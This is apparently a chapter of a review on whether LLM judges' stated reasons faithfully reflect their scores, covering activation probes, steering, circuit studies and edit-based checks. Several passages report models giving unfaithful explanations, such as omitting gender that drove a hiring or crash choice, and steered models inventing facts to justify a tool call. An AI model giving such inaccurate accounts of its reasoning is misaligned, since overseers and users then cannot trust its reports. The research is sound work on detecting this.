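Asking for reasons first can change the score a great deal. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times each. Every set contained faults such as repetition or contradictions. These are the mean scores for three of the models in one output format:

| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
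|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| gpt-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The older GPT-4 rated the dialogues about two points worse when it gave its reasons first, although the reasons were similar in both orders. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasons influenced the score when they were written first. The prompt also included special rules, one of which told the model to prioritize the number of issues over their impact. When the researchers removed these rules in a test on one set of dialogues, the gaps between the orders shrank. A rule about counting issues may be easier to follow when the model has just listed them.

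The newer GPT-4 gave nearly the same scores in both orders. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which order was more accurate. All four models date from 2023.

The newer GPT-4's mean score also rose from 6.74 to 7.69 when the prompt asked for reasons after the score. The model hadn't written the reasons yet when it gave the score, so they can't have raised it. The likely cause is the wording of the longer prompt, which told the model to point out issues. A change in scores when a prompt asks for reasons is therefore weak evidence that the reasons affected the scores.

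In one essay-scoring experiment, by contrast, a model did better when it wrote the score before the reasons. Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, trained a small model to score essays from the ASAP collection and justify each score. To create the training examples, they gave a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, each essay with its human scores and had it explain the scores. The small model's weighted kappa with the human scores averaged .711 across traits when it learned to write the score first, and .682 when it learned to write the reasons first. GPT-4 then rated rationales from 100 samples and gave the score-first ones higher ratings for coherence, accuracy, completeness and specificity.

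These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The explanations in the training data were post-hoc by design, because the larger model received the scores but not the human graders' reasons. The rationales that looked best couldn't have influenced the score.

The explanations did help the small model during training. A version trained on scores alone reached only .664, so learning to write reasons after the score improved its scoring. Do and colleagues suggest that the model learned to choose scores it could justify. It may also have learned from the explanations which features of an essay matter.

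### Removing the reasons

If a judge always settled its verdict before explaining it, it would give much the same verdicts without the explanation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 judges explain and then decide which of two answers was better. They then repeated the test but told the judges to give only the verdict. The test used 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers in the hard set.

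Every judge saw each pair in both orders. The table shows, for six of the judges, how often the two verdicts were inconsistent:

| Judge | Easy pairs, with → without explanation | Hard pairs, with → without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% → 12.9% | 38.8% → 38.6% |
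| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs, while some of the best do as well or better without it. Some results don't fit this conclusion. GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on hard pairs but improved without explanations, and Qwen3-4B barely changed while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse.

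Explanations, or the request for them, evidently affect many judges' verdicts, but the test measured consistency, not accuracy. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also reasoning models, so they probably wrote thinking text before the verdict even when the prompt told them not to explain.

Removing the reasoning text may also change how the model operates. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read group conversations and decide at given moments whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The study includes a control that the test of judges lacks, although its task isn't judging. The model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it answered without reasoning, compared with 23% if it reasoned first.

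Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. So disrupting the usual format was enough to push the model back toward speaking up. Decisions stayed closer to the original ones with the first half of the real reasoning than with the filler, so the content also had a modest effect. A judge that has to skip its explanation may likewise score differently because the usual format is disrupted, and the test of 13 judges can't separate that effect from the loss of the reasons.

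### What activations can show

Researchers look for a decision before it appears in the text by examining a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes for each token in each layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as the verdict the model will give. Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes.

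Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that people often run together. Take the 8 for accuracy on the history essay:

- The information can be decoded. A probe predicts the 8 before the judge has written anything. Perhaps the judge has already decided. But perhaps the activations only record which dates are right, and the probe has learned for itself that such essays get an 8.
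- Changing the information changes the score. Someone alters the activations and the judge writes 5. The score clearly responds to the alteration, but the altered activations may be unlike any that occur in ordinary grading.
- The judge used the information. When nobody interfered, this is what made the score an 8.

Whether shown work is faithful depends on what the judge used, which is harder to establish than decoding or causal influence. Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence for both decoding and causal influence, but state that they have not shown use.

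### Choices that come before the reasoning

The clearest evidence of early decisions comes from tool use, not judging. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models requests, each with a list of available tools, and recorded whether the model called a tool. A probe predicted the choice from the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning. Its AUROC was above .90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above .95 in three. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

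The researchers then tried to change the choice, a technique called *steering*:

new activation = old activation + α × (average before a tool call − average before no tool call)

A positive α pushes the model toward a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. At the strongest settings, 11% to 79% of choices flipped, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. The range in the paper's abstract is 7% to 79%. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices.

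One request was to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play songs. When steered, it argued that the volume tool must be the right one and set the volume to 100.

Such arguments were common when steering added a tool call. On one benchmark, steering made Qwen3-4B switch to a tool call in 62 cases. Two language models classified the new reasoning and agreed in 58 of them. In 53, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes that supported the call. When steering removed a tool call, the model more often hedged at length.

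So a model can write reasons for a choice that someone else has pushed it into. The experiment is weaker evidence about when the model makes its choice. The researchers took the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so it may have changed the choice halfway through or at the end. Qwen3-4B flipped more often when it reasoned (26 to 62%) than when it answered immediately (18 to 29%), which is consistent with the direction having much of its effect during the reasoning.

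The main results also don't compare the probe with a classifier given only the text of the request. When a user asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control, it's easy to guess that the model won't call a tool. The probe may be detecting easy cases rather than the model's decisions.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a single question, also unrelated to judging, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had confidently recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be there to be washed. Qwen3-8B made the same mistake in 194 of 210 answers, and letting it reason at length hardly helped.

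Jo then used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B stated its answer, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, compared with 4 of 23 for activations from unrelated prompts. This is preliminary evidence at best. The question itself suggests walking, so the oracle's readings may reflect the question rather than a decision. They also came after most of the reasoning. Before Qwen3-8B had written anything, the oracle's reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 cases that ended with that answer, and the later increase wasn't statistically significant.

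The oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Jo tested it on activations from the words in which the model recommended walking. It identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, and in 2 of 16 when the question was open-ended.

Six of the 22 cases ended with the correct answer, to drive. In five of these, the oracle's reading just before the answer was still "walk". If the readings are right, the model was leaning toward "walk" and then answered "drive". Similarly, finding with a probe that a judge leans toward 7 before it writes its reasons would not prove that the score was settled.

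### A decision that forms during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent compared their probe with a classifier that had only the text. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason about whether to speak up, the probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of .664. The text classifier scored .631, and the gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty in either figure. The probe's AUROC stayed near the text baseline through most of the reasoning, then rose to .976 at the end.

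They also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. A probe could predict this version's decision almost perfectly (.997) before the model wrote anything. This shows that the method can find an early decision when there is one, so its failure to find one in the reasoning model is more convincing. The .976 is less informative because the model has written out its reasoning by then, and the probe may be picking up the conclusion from that text.

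Difficulty may explain the contrast with tool choices. It is often obvious from a request whether a suitable tool exists, whereas Qwen3-8B missed 58% of the right moments to speak, even with reasoning. If the same holds for grading, a judge may decide to fail a nearly blank essay as soon as it reads it, but arrive at a 6 or a 7 for clarity only while it writes. This is a guess, since neither study involved grading.

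Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, had four small models judge pairs of answers from JudgeBench in both orders. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 31% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge, while rerunning 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts. A probe predicted from a single run which winners would change, with AUROCs ranging from .621 for Llama-3.1-8B to .850 for Qwen3-8B.

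The probe did better than a combination of the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to each verdict, the lengths of the answers and its choice. It also worked on MT-Bench without retraining (.685 to .853). A probe of a judge's activations can thus flag verdicts that may depend on the order of the answers, even when the judge's stated confidence is a poor guide.

However, this isn't evidence that the judge decided before writing its reasons. The prompt asked for brief reasoning and a confidence score before the verdict, and the researchers recorded the activations after that text, just before the verdict. They also predicted whether the verdict was fragile, not what it would be. Shaik and colleagues claim only that this information can be decoded. The judge may not use it, and the probe may partly be detecting pairs that are hard to separate.

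### An evaluator and an output stage

Other studies examine where in the network a score forms. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a judge's verdict can change when the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Because 3 is the midpoint of the scale, the two answers don't flatly contradict each other, but they illustrate the problem.

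The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that deserved opposite ratings and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference. They did this for ratings from 1 to 5 and again for labels such as yes and no. Some parts of the network, mostly in the middle and later layers, mattered for both formats, and the paper calls these the *latent evaluator*. Others mattered for only one format, and the paper treats them as an output stage that turns the evaluation into a number or a word.

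In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in ratings. Switching off the shared parts ruined the ratings, but in four of the five models it generally hurt performance on knowledge tests less than switching off a random set of the same size. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% when random sets were switched off, so the same parts seem to serve both judgment and knowledge in that model.

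To test whether the shared parts carry the evaluation, the researchers recorded their activations on a prompt that deserved 5 stars and transplanted them into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get "No". The table shows how often the answer flipped to the positive label:

| Model | Grammar | Inference | Similarity | Reviews | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
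| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 4% | – | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence of a shared evaluator is strong. Elsewhere the transplant usually failed, and the flip rate was below 10% in 11 of the 24 cells. A few cells also have 26 pairs or fewer. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output stage, which they think doesn't accept the transplanted signal. They acknowledge that the evaluation itself might instead depend on the format in those cases. They favor their explanation partly because a more targeted intervention on the same parts of the network did change the answers.

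If they are right, a judge can evaluate an essay the same way twice and still write different results because it has to give a number one time and a label the next. The judge would have no reason to mention this in a rationale about the essay. The output stage might also help explain why so many scores changed when researchers replaced a rubric's numbers with Roman numerals, though the circuit study didn't test that.

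A shared evaluator doesn't imply a halo effect, because a model could use the same parts of its network to assess accuracy for one criterion and clarity for the next, and reach independent results. Testing for a halo inside the network requires checking whether the evaluation of one criterion carries over to another on the same essay, but in these tasks the model gave only one rating at a time.

### Can the activations know better than the verdict?

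The largest study of judges' activations is the one by Mukherjee and Sitaram, who examined 64 open models. Their main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is in fact worse. They asked whether judges that chose the wrong answer still had the information needed to choose the right one. These are averages over 50 judges:

| How the winner is chosen | Agreement with the human label |
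|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always picking the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| A probe on the judge's activations | 84.6% |
| The same probe with surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The gap between 45.6% and 84.6% is weak evidence that the judges knew the right answer and failed to say it, because always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% as a result of how the benchmark was built. A probe that could not use length, position or several other surface features gives a fairer figure of 68.6%, which is still well above the verdicts and the shuffled labels.

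The probe also had an advantage over the judges because it was trained on human labels from the same benchmark. Activations contain many details about both answers, and training on the labels could teach the probe which ones matter. The result therefore shows that the information could be decoded from the activations, but not that any judge had reached the right verdict internally and then overridden it.

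The advantage was largest on benchmarks where the length of an answer strongly predicted the human label. On two of the eight benchmarks of paired answers, the order-averaged verdict was slightly more accurate than the researchers' simpler probe (54.5% against 54.0%, and 58.2% against 56.3%).

On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the activations gave no advantage over the score the judge wrote. Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that such tasks involve no comparison between answers that position or length could bias. These two tasks are the closest to filling in a scoring sheet, and their results give no sign that the activations contained a better judgment than the written score.

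To find where verdicts form, the researchers copied activations from a run on altered input into a normal run, one layer at a time. For the median judge, the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict was 58% of the way through the network. A simple readout of the activations didn't match the final verdict until 91% of the way through. In a network with 36 layers, those are roughly layers 21 and 33.

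Layers in between can apparently hold the verdict in a form that the rest of the network can use but a simple readout can't detect. This is also a reason for caution about the study of when to speak, because a probe may find no decision before the reasoning even when one exists.

For rubric scoring, the decision formed in later layers, at 90 to 100% of the model's depth. Every token passes through all the layers, so the decision could have formed before the first word of the rationale or after the last.

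The interventions show that changing a judge's activations changes its verdict, but how early the verdict could be flipped was unrelated to how much the probe improved on it (a correlation of .06). We would expect some relationship if the interventions and the probe were tracking the same decision.

The study also tested a common shortcut that estimates each component's importance without removing it. The estimates correlated only .31 with the measured effects. The circuit study used a related kind of estimate to find its evaluator, so its transplants and other interventions matter more than its initial map.

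### Steering a judge's biases

Mukherjee and Sitaram also found pathways that carry position and length bias, and could switch them off. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score one answer from 1 to 10, and looked for similar signals behind seven kinds of cue. The cues included a prefix such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" and a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. Four of the seven kinds left the answer itself unchanged.

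The researchers took answers whose scores a cue had clearly shifted and compared the judge's activations with and without the cue. The typical difference gives a *bias direction*. In three open judges, adding this direction to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present moved the score back toward normal. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

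Restoring a score by subtracting a direction does not by itself show that the direction is specific to one cue. A direction that simply represented "low score" would also raise the score when subtracted, whatever had lowered it. Xu and colleagues tested for this by swapping the directions of different cues, and report that the results rule it out. They don't claim that the cue normally acts through this direction. To show that, they would have to trace the cue's effect through the network and find that it disappears when this route is blocked.

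The direction is useful even if the judge normally relies on something else. On three benchmarks held out from training, a simple predictor based on bias directions identified answers whose scores a cue would lower with an AUROC of .82, compared with about .63 for a predictor that used only the text. Such a check could flag a score for review when the rationale doesn't mention the label.

The default prompts called for a score without reasoning before it, so the experiments don't show how a steered judge would explain its score. If it behaved like the models that switched to a tool call under steering, it might invent faults in the essay to justify the lower score.

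## How can a stated scoring procedure be checked?

Few people who receive a scoring sheet can inspect the judge's activations, but most checks need only the sheet or a way to run the judge again. The table shows seven checks applied to the history essay with scores of 8, 6 and 9 and a total of 7.6, roughly in order of the effort they take.

| Check | Prediction if the sheet is faithful | Result that would refute it | Failure it can't detect |
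|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the total | 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6 | Any other total | A judge that chose 7.6 first and fitted the scores to it |
| Grade the same essay many times | Each total is the sum of that run's scores, and the totals vary about as much as the scores imply | Criterion scores that change while the total stays put | A bias that is the same in every run |
| Compare each reason with its score | The faults named would justify a 6 for clarity | A reason that contradicts its score or would fit any score | Reasons chosen to fit the score |
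| Correct the one wrong date | Accuracy rises, the other scores don't, and the total rises by half as much as accuracy | No rise in accuracy, or a similar rise in all three scores | Influences that nobody edited |
| Exchange the weights of accuracy and clarity | The criterion scores stay the same and the total falls to 7.2 | A total that stays near 7.6 | Criterion scores that all come from one general impression |
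| Swap the label naming the author | No change beyond noise | A larger change | Cues that nobody thought to test |
| Probe or alter the activations | No early signal for the total that drives the criterion scores | An early signal for the total that the judge demonstrably used to choose the criterion scores | A decision in a form the probe can't read |

Some of these checks catch problems that others miss. For example, recomputation does not detect backward fitting, but changing the weights may reveal it. A sheet that passes every check could still be unfaithful in a way none of them tests.

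### Repeating the run

Rerunning the unchanged essay shows how much the scores vary by chance. It can also reveal backward fitting. Suppose each criterion score has a standard deviation of 0.65 between runs, and the three scores vary independently. A total calculated from them then has a standard deviation of

√((0.5 × 0.65)² + (0.3 × 0.65)² + (0.2 × 0.65)²) = 0.40

If the totals hardly vary, the criterion scores must be offsetting one another, as they would if the judge picked a total of 7.6 first and then chose scores to reach it. A halo effect makes the total vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.65 if all three scores rise and fall together. Neither pattern is conclusive. For example, the total would also stay steady if the judge counted the same fault under clarity in one run and under completeness in the next.

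Noise limits what the later checks can find. Suppose the total has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.4, and an auditor grades each essay once before an edit and once after. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.4 = 0.57. For an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.4²) / 0.2² ≈ 63

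Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 10 pairs, while detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 250. These numbers assume the edit affects every essay equally, and the auditor needs more pairs if it doesn't. A student disputing one grade would need about 63 runs of each version of the essay.

Testing many cues makes false positives more likely. If seven labels are each tested at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%. Dividing the 5% level by seven keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of pairs needed to about 100 per label.

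A result of "no significant change" can also mislead. If 63 pairs show an average shift of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval still runs from −0.14 to +0.14, so the test could miss a shift of a tenth of a point caused by an author's name.

### Do the reasons support the score?

A reader can compare a reason with its score without running the judge again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, automated this comparison for medical and scientific answers. Their main version covers judges that decide whether an answer meets a criterion. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, acts as auditor. It reads the answer, the criterion, and the judge's reasons and verdict, then decides whether the reasons support the verdict:

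- For "met", the reasons must support every required part of the criterion.
- For "not met", they need to identify only one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient.
- Reasons that are too vague to justify the verdict count as inconsistent.

The consistency score is the share of audited verdicts that pass the audit. The study compared two judges on answers from two models in two subjects, eight settings in all. In seven of them, the judge's reasons were more consistent with its verdict when it gave the verdict first. Pass-or-fail verdicts were also more consistent with their reasons than scores from 0 to 10 in seven of the eight settings. Judging all the criteria in one request substantially reduced consistency for the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-20B.

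A reason that supports its score may still be a rationalization. In the result about order, reasons written after the verdict got the higher consistency scores, even though they can't have produced it. A judge that has already given its verdict can pick reasons that fit, while one that writes its reasons first may list two serious faults and then pass the answer anyway. Such a contradiction is worth finding because it shows that the verdict didn't follow from the reasons as written.

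The auditor would accept two long, confusing sections as a reason for the history essay's 6 in clarity, even if undefined jargon had caused the entire deduction. To detect this, someone has to change the essay and score it again.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) set out the logic of such edits. Its method alters a text so that scores should fall on one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it, but stay the same on the rest. Predicting the effect of a corrected date in the history essay therefore requires reading the rubric first. If completeness requires five correctly dated events, the completeness score should rise too.

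*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used some edits designed to lower the score and others designed to leave it unchanged. An auditor can make a similar comparison by correcting the date in one copy of the essay and only changing its format in another. If the accuracy score rises equally in both, the correction didn't cause the increase.

Changing only one thing about an essay is hard. Replacing jargon with plain words may also make the essay longer, or make its author seem less expert. Shortening a long section may remove facts. It helps to make the same change in more than one way, for example by defining the jargon in one copy and deleting it in another.

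Changing the weights avoids this problem because the essay stays the same. With accuracy weighted at 0.3 and clarity at 0.5, the original scores give 2.4 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 7.2. A judge that had already chosen a total of about 7.6 could raise clarity to 7 to get 7.7. The sum would be correct in both cases, so the auditor should also check whether the clarity score changed, since the essay is no clearer than before. Reversing the scale also changes the instructions without changing the essay. If the judge gives an overall judgment instead of a sum, the auditor can estimate its weights by regression.

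### Comparing effects with explanations

Edits can also test a whole set of reasons at once. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared what changed a model's answers with what its explanations cited:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the separate pieces of information in a question, such as two job candidates' ages. The paper calls these *concepts*.
2. The helper rewrites the question to remove or replace one concept at a time.
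3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The researchers measure each concept's effect, meaning how much the answers change when the concept does.
5. The helper reads the explanations, and the researchers calculate how often they present each concept as an influence on the answer.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these mention rates.

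For the fourth step, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

effect = Σ p′(y) × log(p′(y) / p(y))

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit, p′(y) is the probability after it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the probabilities don't change, the effect is 0. If an edit changes an 80–20 split between two answers to 50–50, the effect is 0.22. The study averages the effect over the different edits to each concept. It also uses a statistical model that pools information across questions, because a single question may contain only a few concepts.

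For a scoring sheet, the effect of each influence can be measured as the average change in the score. Suppose correcting the date changes the relevant criterion score by 0.3 points, shortening the long sections changes it by 0.1, and defining the jargon changes it by 1.1. If the rationales cite these things 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, the correlation between effect and citation rate is −0.95, because the judge mostly cites the influences that affect its scores least.

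In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 answers. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

The main experiments used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions. These are the faithfulness scores, with 90% intervals:

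| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .75 (.42 to 1.00) | .50 (.18 to .77) |
| GPT-4o | .56 (.24 to .86) | .34 (.05 to .65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .62 (.28 to .91) | .30 (.01 to .59) |

Matton and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap too much for confidence in that ranking. The separate effects and mention rates are more informative than the single score. On the social questions, the GPT models almost always cited what the people were doing, whether or not it affected the answer, and left out the people's social identity even when that affected the answer.

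One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked about long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. This mismatch could mean that the explanations were unfaithful, or it could be partly due to a fault in how the question was edited. The sentence that describes her as alert also describes her as anorexic, so an edit that removed too much of it would have removed the main clue to her condition.

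The method can also miss errors in an explanation because it ignores the direction of an effect. A rationale that says long sections lowered the score would still get credit if they had raised it. Related concepts can hide an effect too. If the essay gives the same date in a paragraph and in a timeline, removing either one may not change the score, even though the judge relied on the date. *LIBERTy* (2026), a later benchmark for explanations that cite concepts, starts from an explicit map of which concepts affect which others, and compares explanations with effects both on individual texts and across a whole dataset.

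### Predicting the next score

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict what the judge will do next. A student who reads that two long sections lowered the clarity score will expect a higher score after shortening them. If the score stays at 6, the explanation has misled the student.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a test for written explanations. A reader sees a model's answer and explanation, then infers its answers to related questions wherever the explanation supports an inference:

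precision = correct predictions / questions where the explanation supports a prediction

For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly was hard to find too, but it answered the opposite.

The study also measures *generality*, the variety of questions an explanation helps with. If a judge wrote "this essay deserves a 6 because of its second paragraph", the explanation might be perfectly precise but of little use for any other essay.

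One of the two tasks was choosing the better of two replies to an online post, which is close to what many judges do. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 93.0% when it wrote them before its choice and 91.5% when it wrote them after. GPT-4 also acted as the reader on this task, and it agreed only weakly with human readers (kappa .30), though the human readers agreed with one another no better (.27). Across the study, people's ratings of how convincing an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (.01).

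The 93% is hard to interpret because the study didn't measure how well a reader would do without the explanation. If small edits rarely change a judge's verdict, a reader who always predicts "no change" will usually be right. Several later studies therefore have readers predict both without and with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

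normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 86%, it prevents 6 of every 20 errors, so the gain is 30%. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 on seven tasks, such as predicting heart disease from a short patient description. The altered cases were real records that differed from the original in one or two details. The researchers argue that artificial edits can produce medically inconsistent patients, and that changing only one detail at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how details interact. Five models, including some of those being explained, read the explanations and predicted the answers to the altered cases. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%.

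In a further analysis of ten models, between 6% and 15% of each model's explanations led all five readers to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always predicted its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so this variation explains less than half of the shortfall.

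Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

They take the difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. The difference appears in every model family but is small. Explanations from another family provided 88 to 95% of the gain, so an outside model can supply most of what helps the reader. Like the reports Nisbett and Wilson collected from people, a rationale can predict a judge's scores well because it draws on a good theory of how such judgments are usually made, even if it doesn't describe how this judge reached this score.

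The gain also depends on who is predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and models predict answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker reader model and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. On one set of questions, the weaker model was right only 41% of the time without explanations, worse than chance. It could probably decline to predict and have that counted as an error, so part of the improvement may come from making more predictions. As in the earlier study, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as those written before it.

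Readers may also answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tells its reader model to follow the style and reasoning of the original answer even if that answer is wrong. Exact predictions are difficult for scoring sheets, so a reader could give a range. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) similarly counts a free-text prediction as correct if the output is among those the reader considered possible. An auditor would have to limit the width of the range, since a range that covers every possible score is always right.

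Developers can train models to pass this kind of test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes training that rewarded reasoning that let another model predict the answer to an altered question. With planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, a monitor's score for detecting whether the cue had changed the answer rose by 35 points. With more varied alterations, predictions improved by only 2 points. The researchers deliberately chose alterations that were hard to predict, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a judge trained to disclose author labels will also explain its clarity scores accurately.

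### Edits and activations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to a model's activations makes this editing unnecessary, though it studied ordinary model behavior rather than scoring by a judge. Its system looks for surprising responses and investigates each one by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code multiplies a random number by a value named "max" and adds another named "min". When the system renamed the values "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names caused the misreading.

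The researchers then showed the original exchange and a proposed edit to a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. In some trials it could also consult one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including the activation oracles in Jo's car-wash study. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested, and they didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google either.

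The tools usually described both the detail being edited and the behavior, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behavior, one tool's descriptions identified the detail as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Similarly, an auditor whose probe finds an author's name and a low score in a judge's activations would still not know whether the name caused the score.

The test allowed the tools only to read activations, so it isn't evidence against steering and other interventions. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used both probes and steering on 25 open-weight models that were scoring essays. But if an auditor can rerun the judge, scoring an edited essay gives a direct answer that reading activations often can't.

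### When another model does the checking

Hundreds of edits and explanations are too many for most people to handle by hand, so nearly all of these studies use models to write the edits, read the explanations or predict the answers. Errors made by these models can be mistaken for properties of the judge.

An auditor may share the judge's mistakes. In the study of reasons and verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the two were consistent, and it was also one of three models whose majority vote determined which verdicts counted as correct. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, came from the same family. If both models misread a criterion in the same way, the auditor could accept the judge's reasons and also vote for its wrong verdict. Using models from different families helps only partly, since Kohli's nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

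Faulty edits cause a different problem, because a judge that correctly keeps its verdict after one looks insensitive to the rubric. Bagaria and colleagues, who had Mistral-7B write their test answers, acknowledge that mistakes in these answers may explain some of the verdicts that failed to flip.

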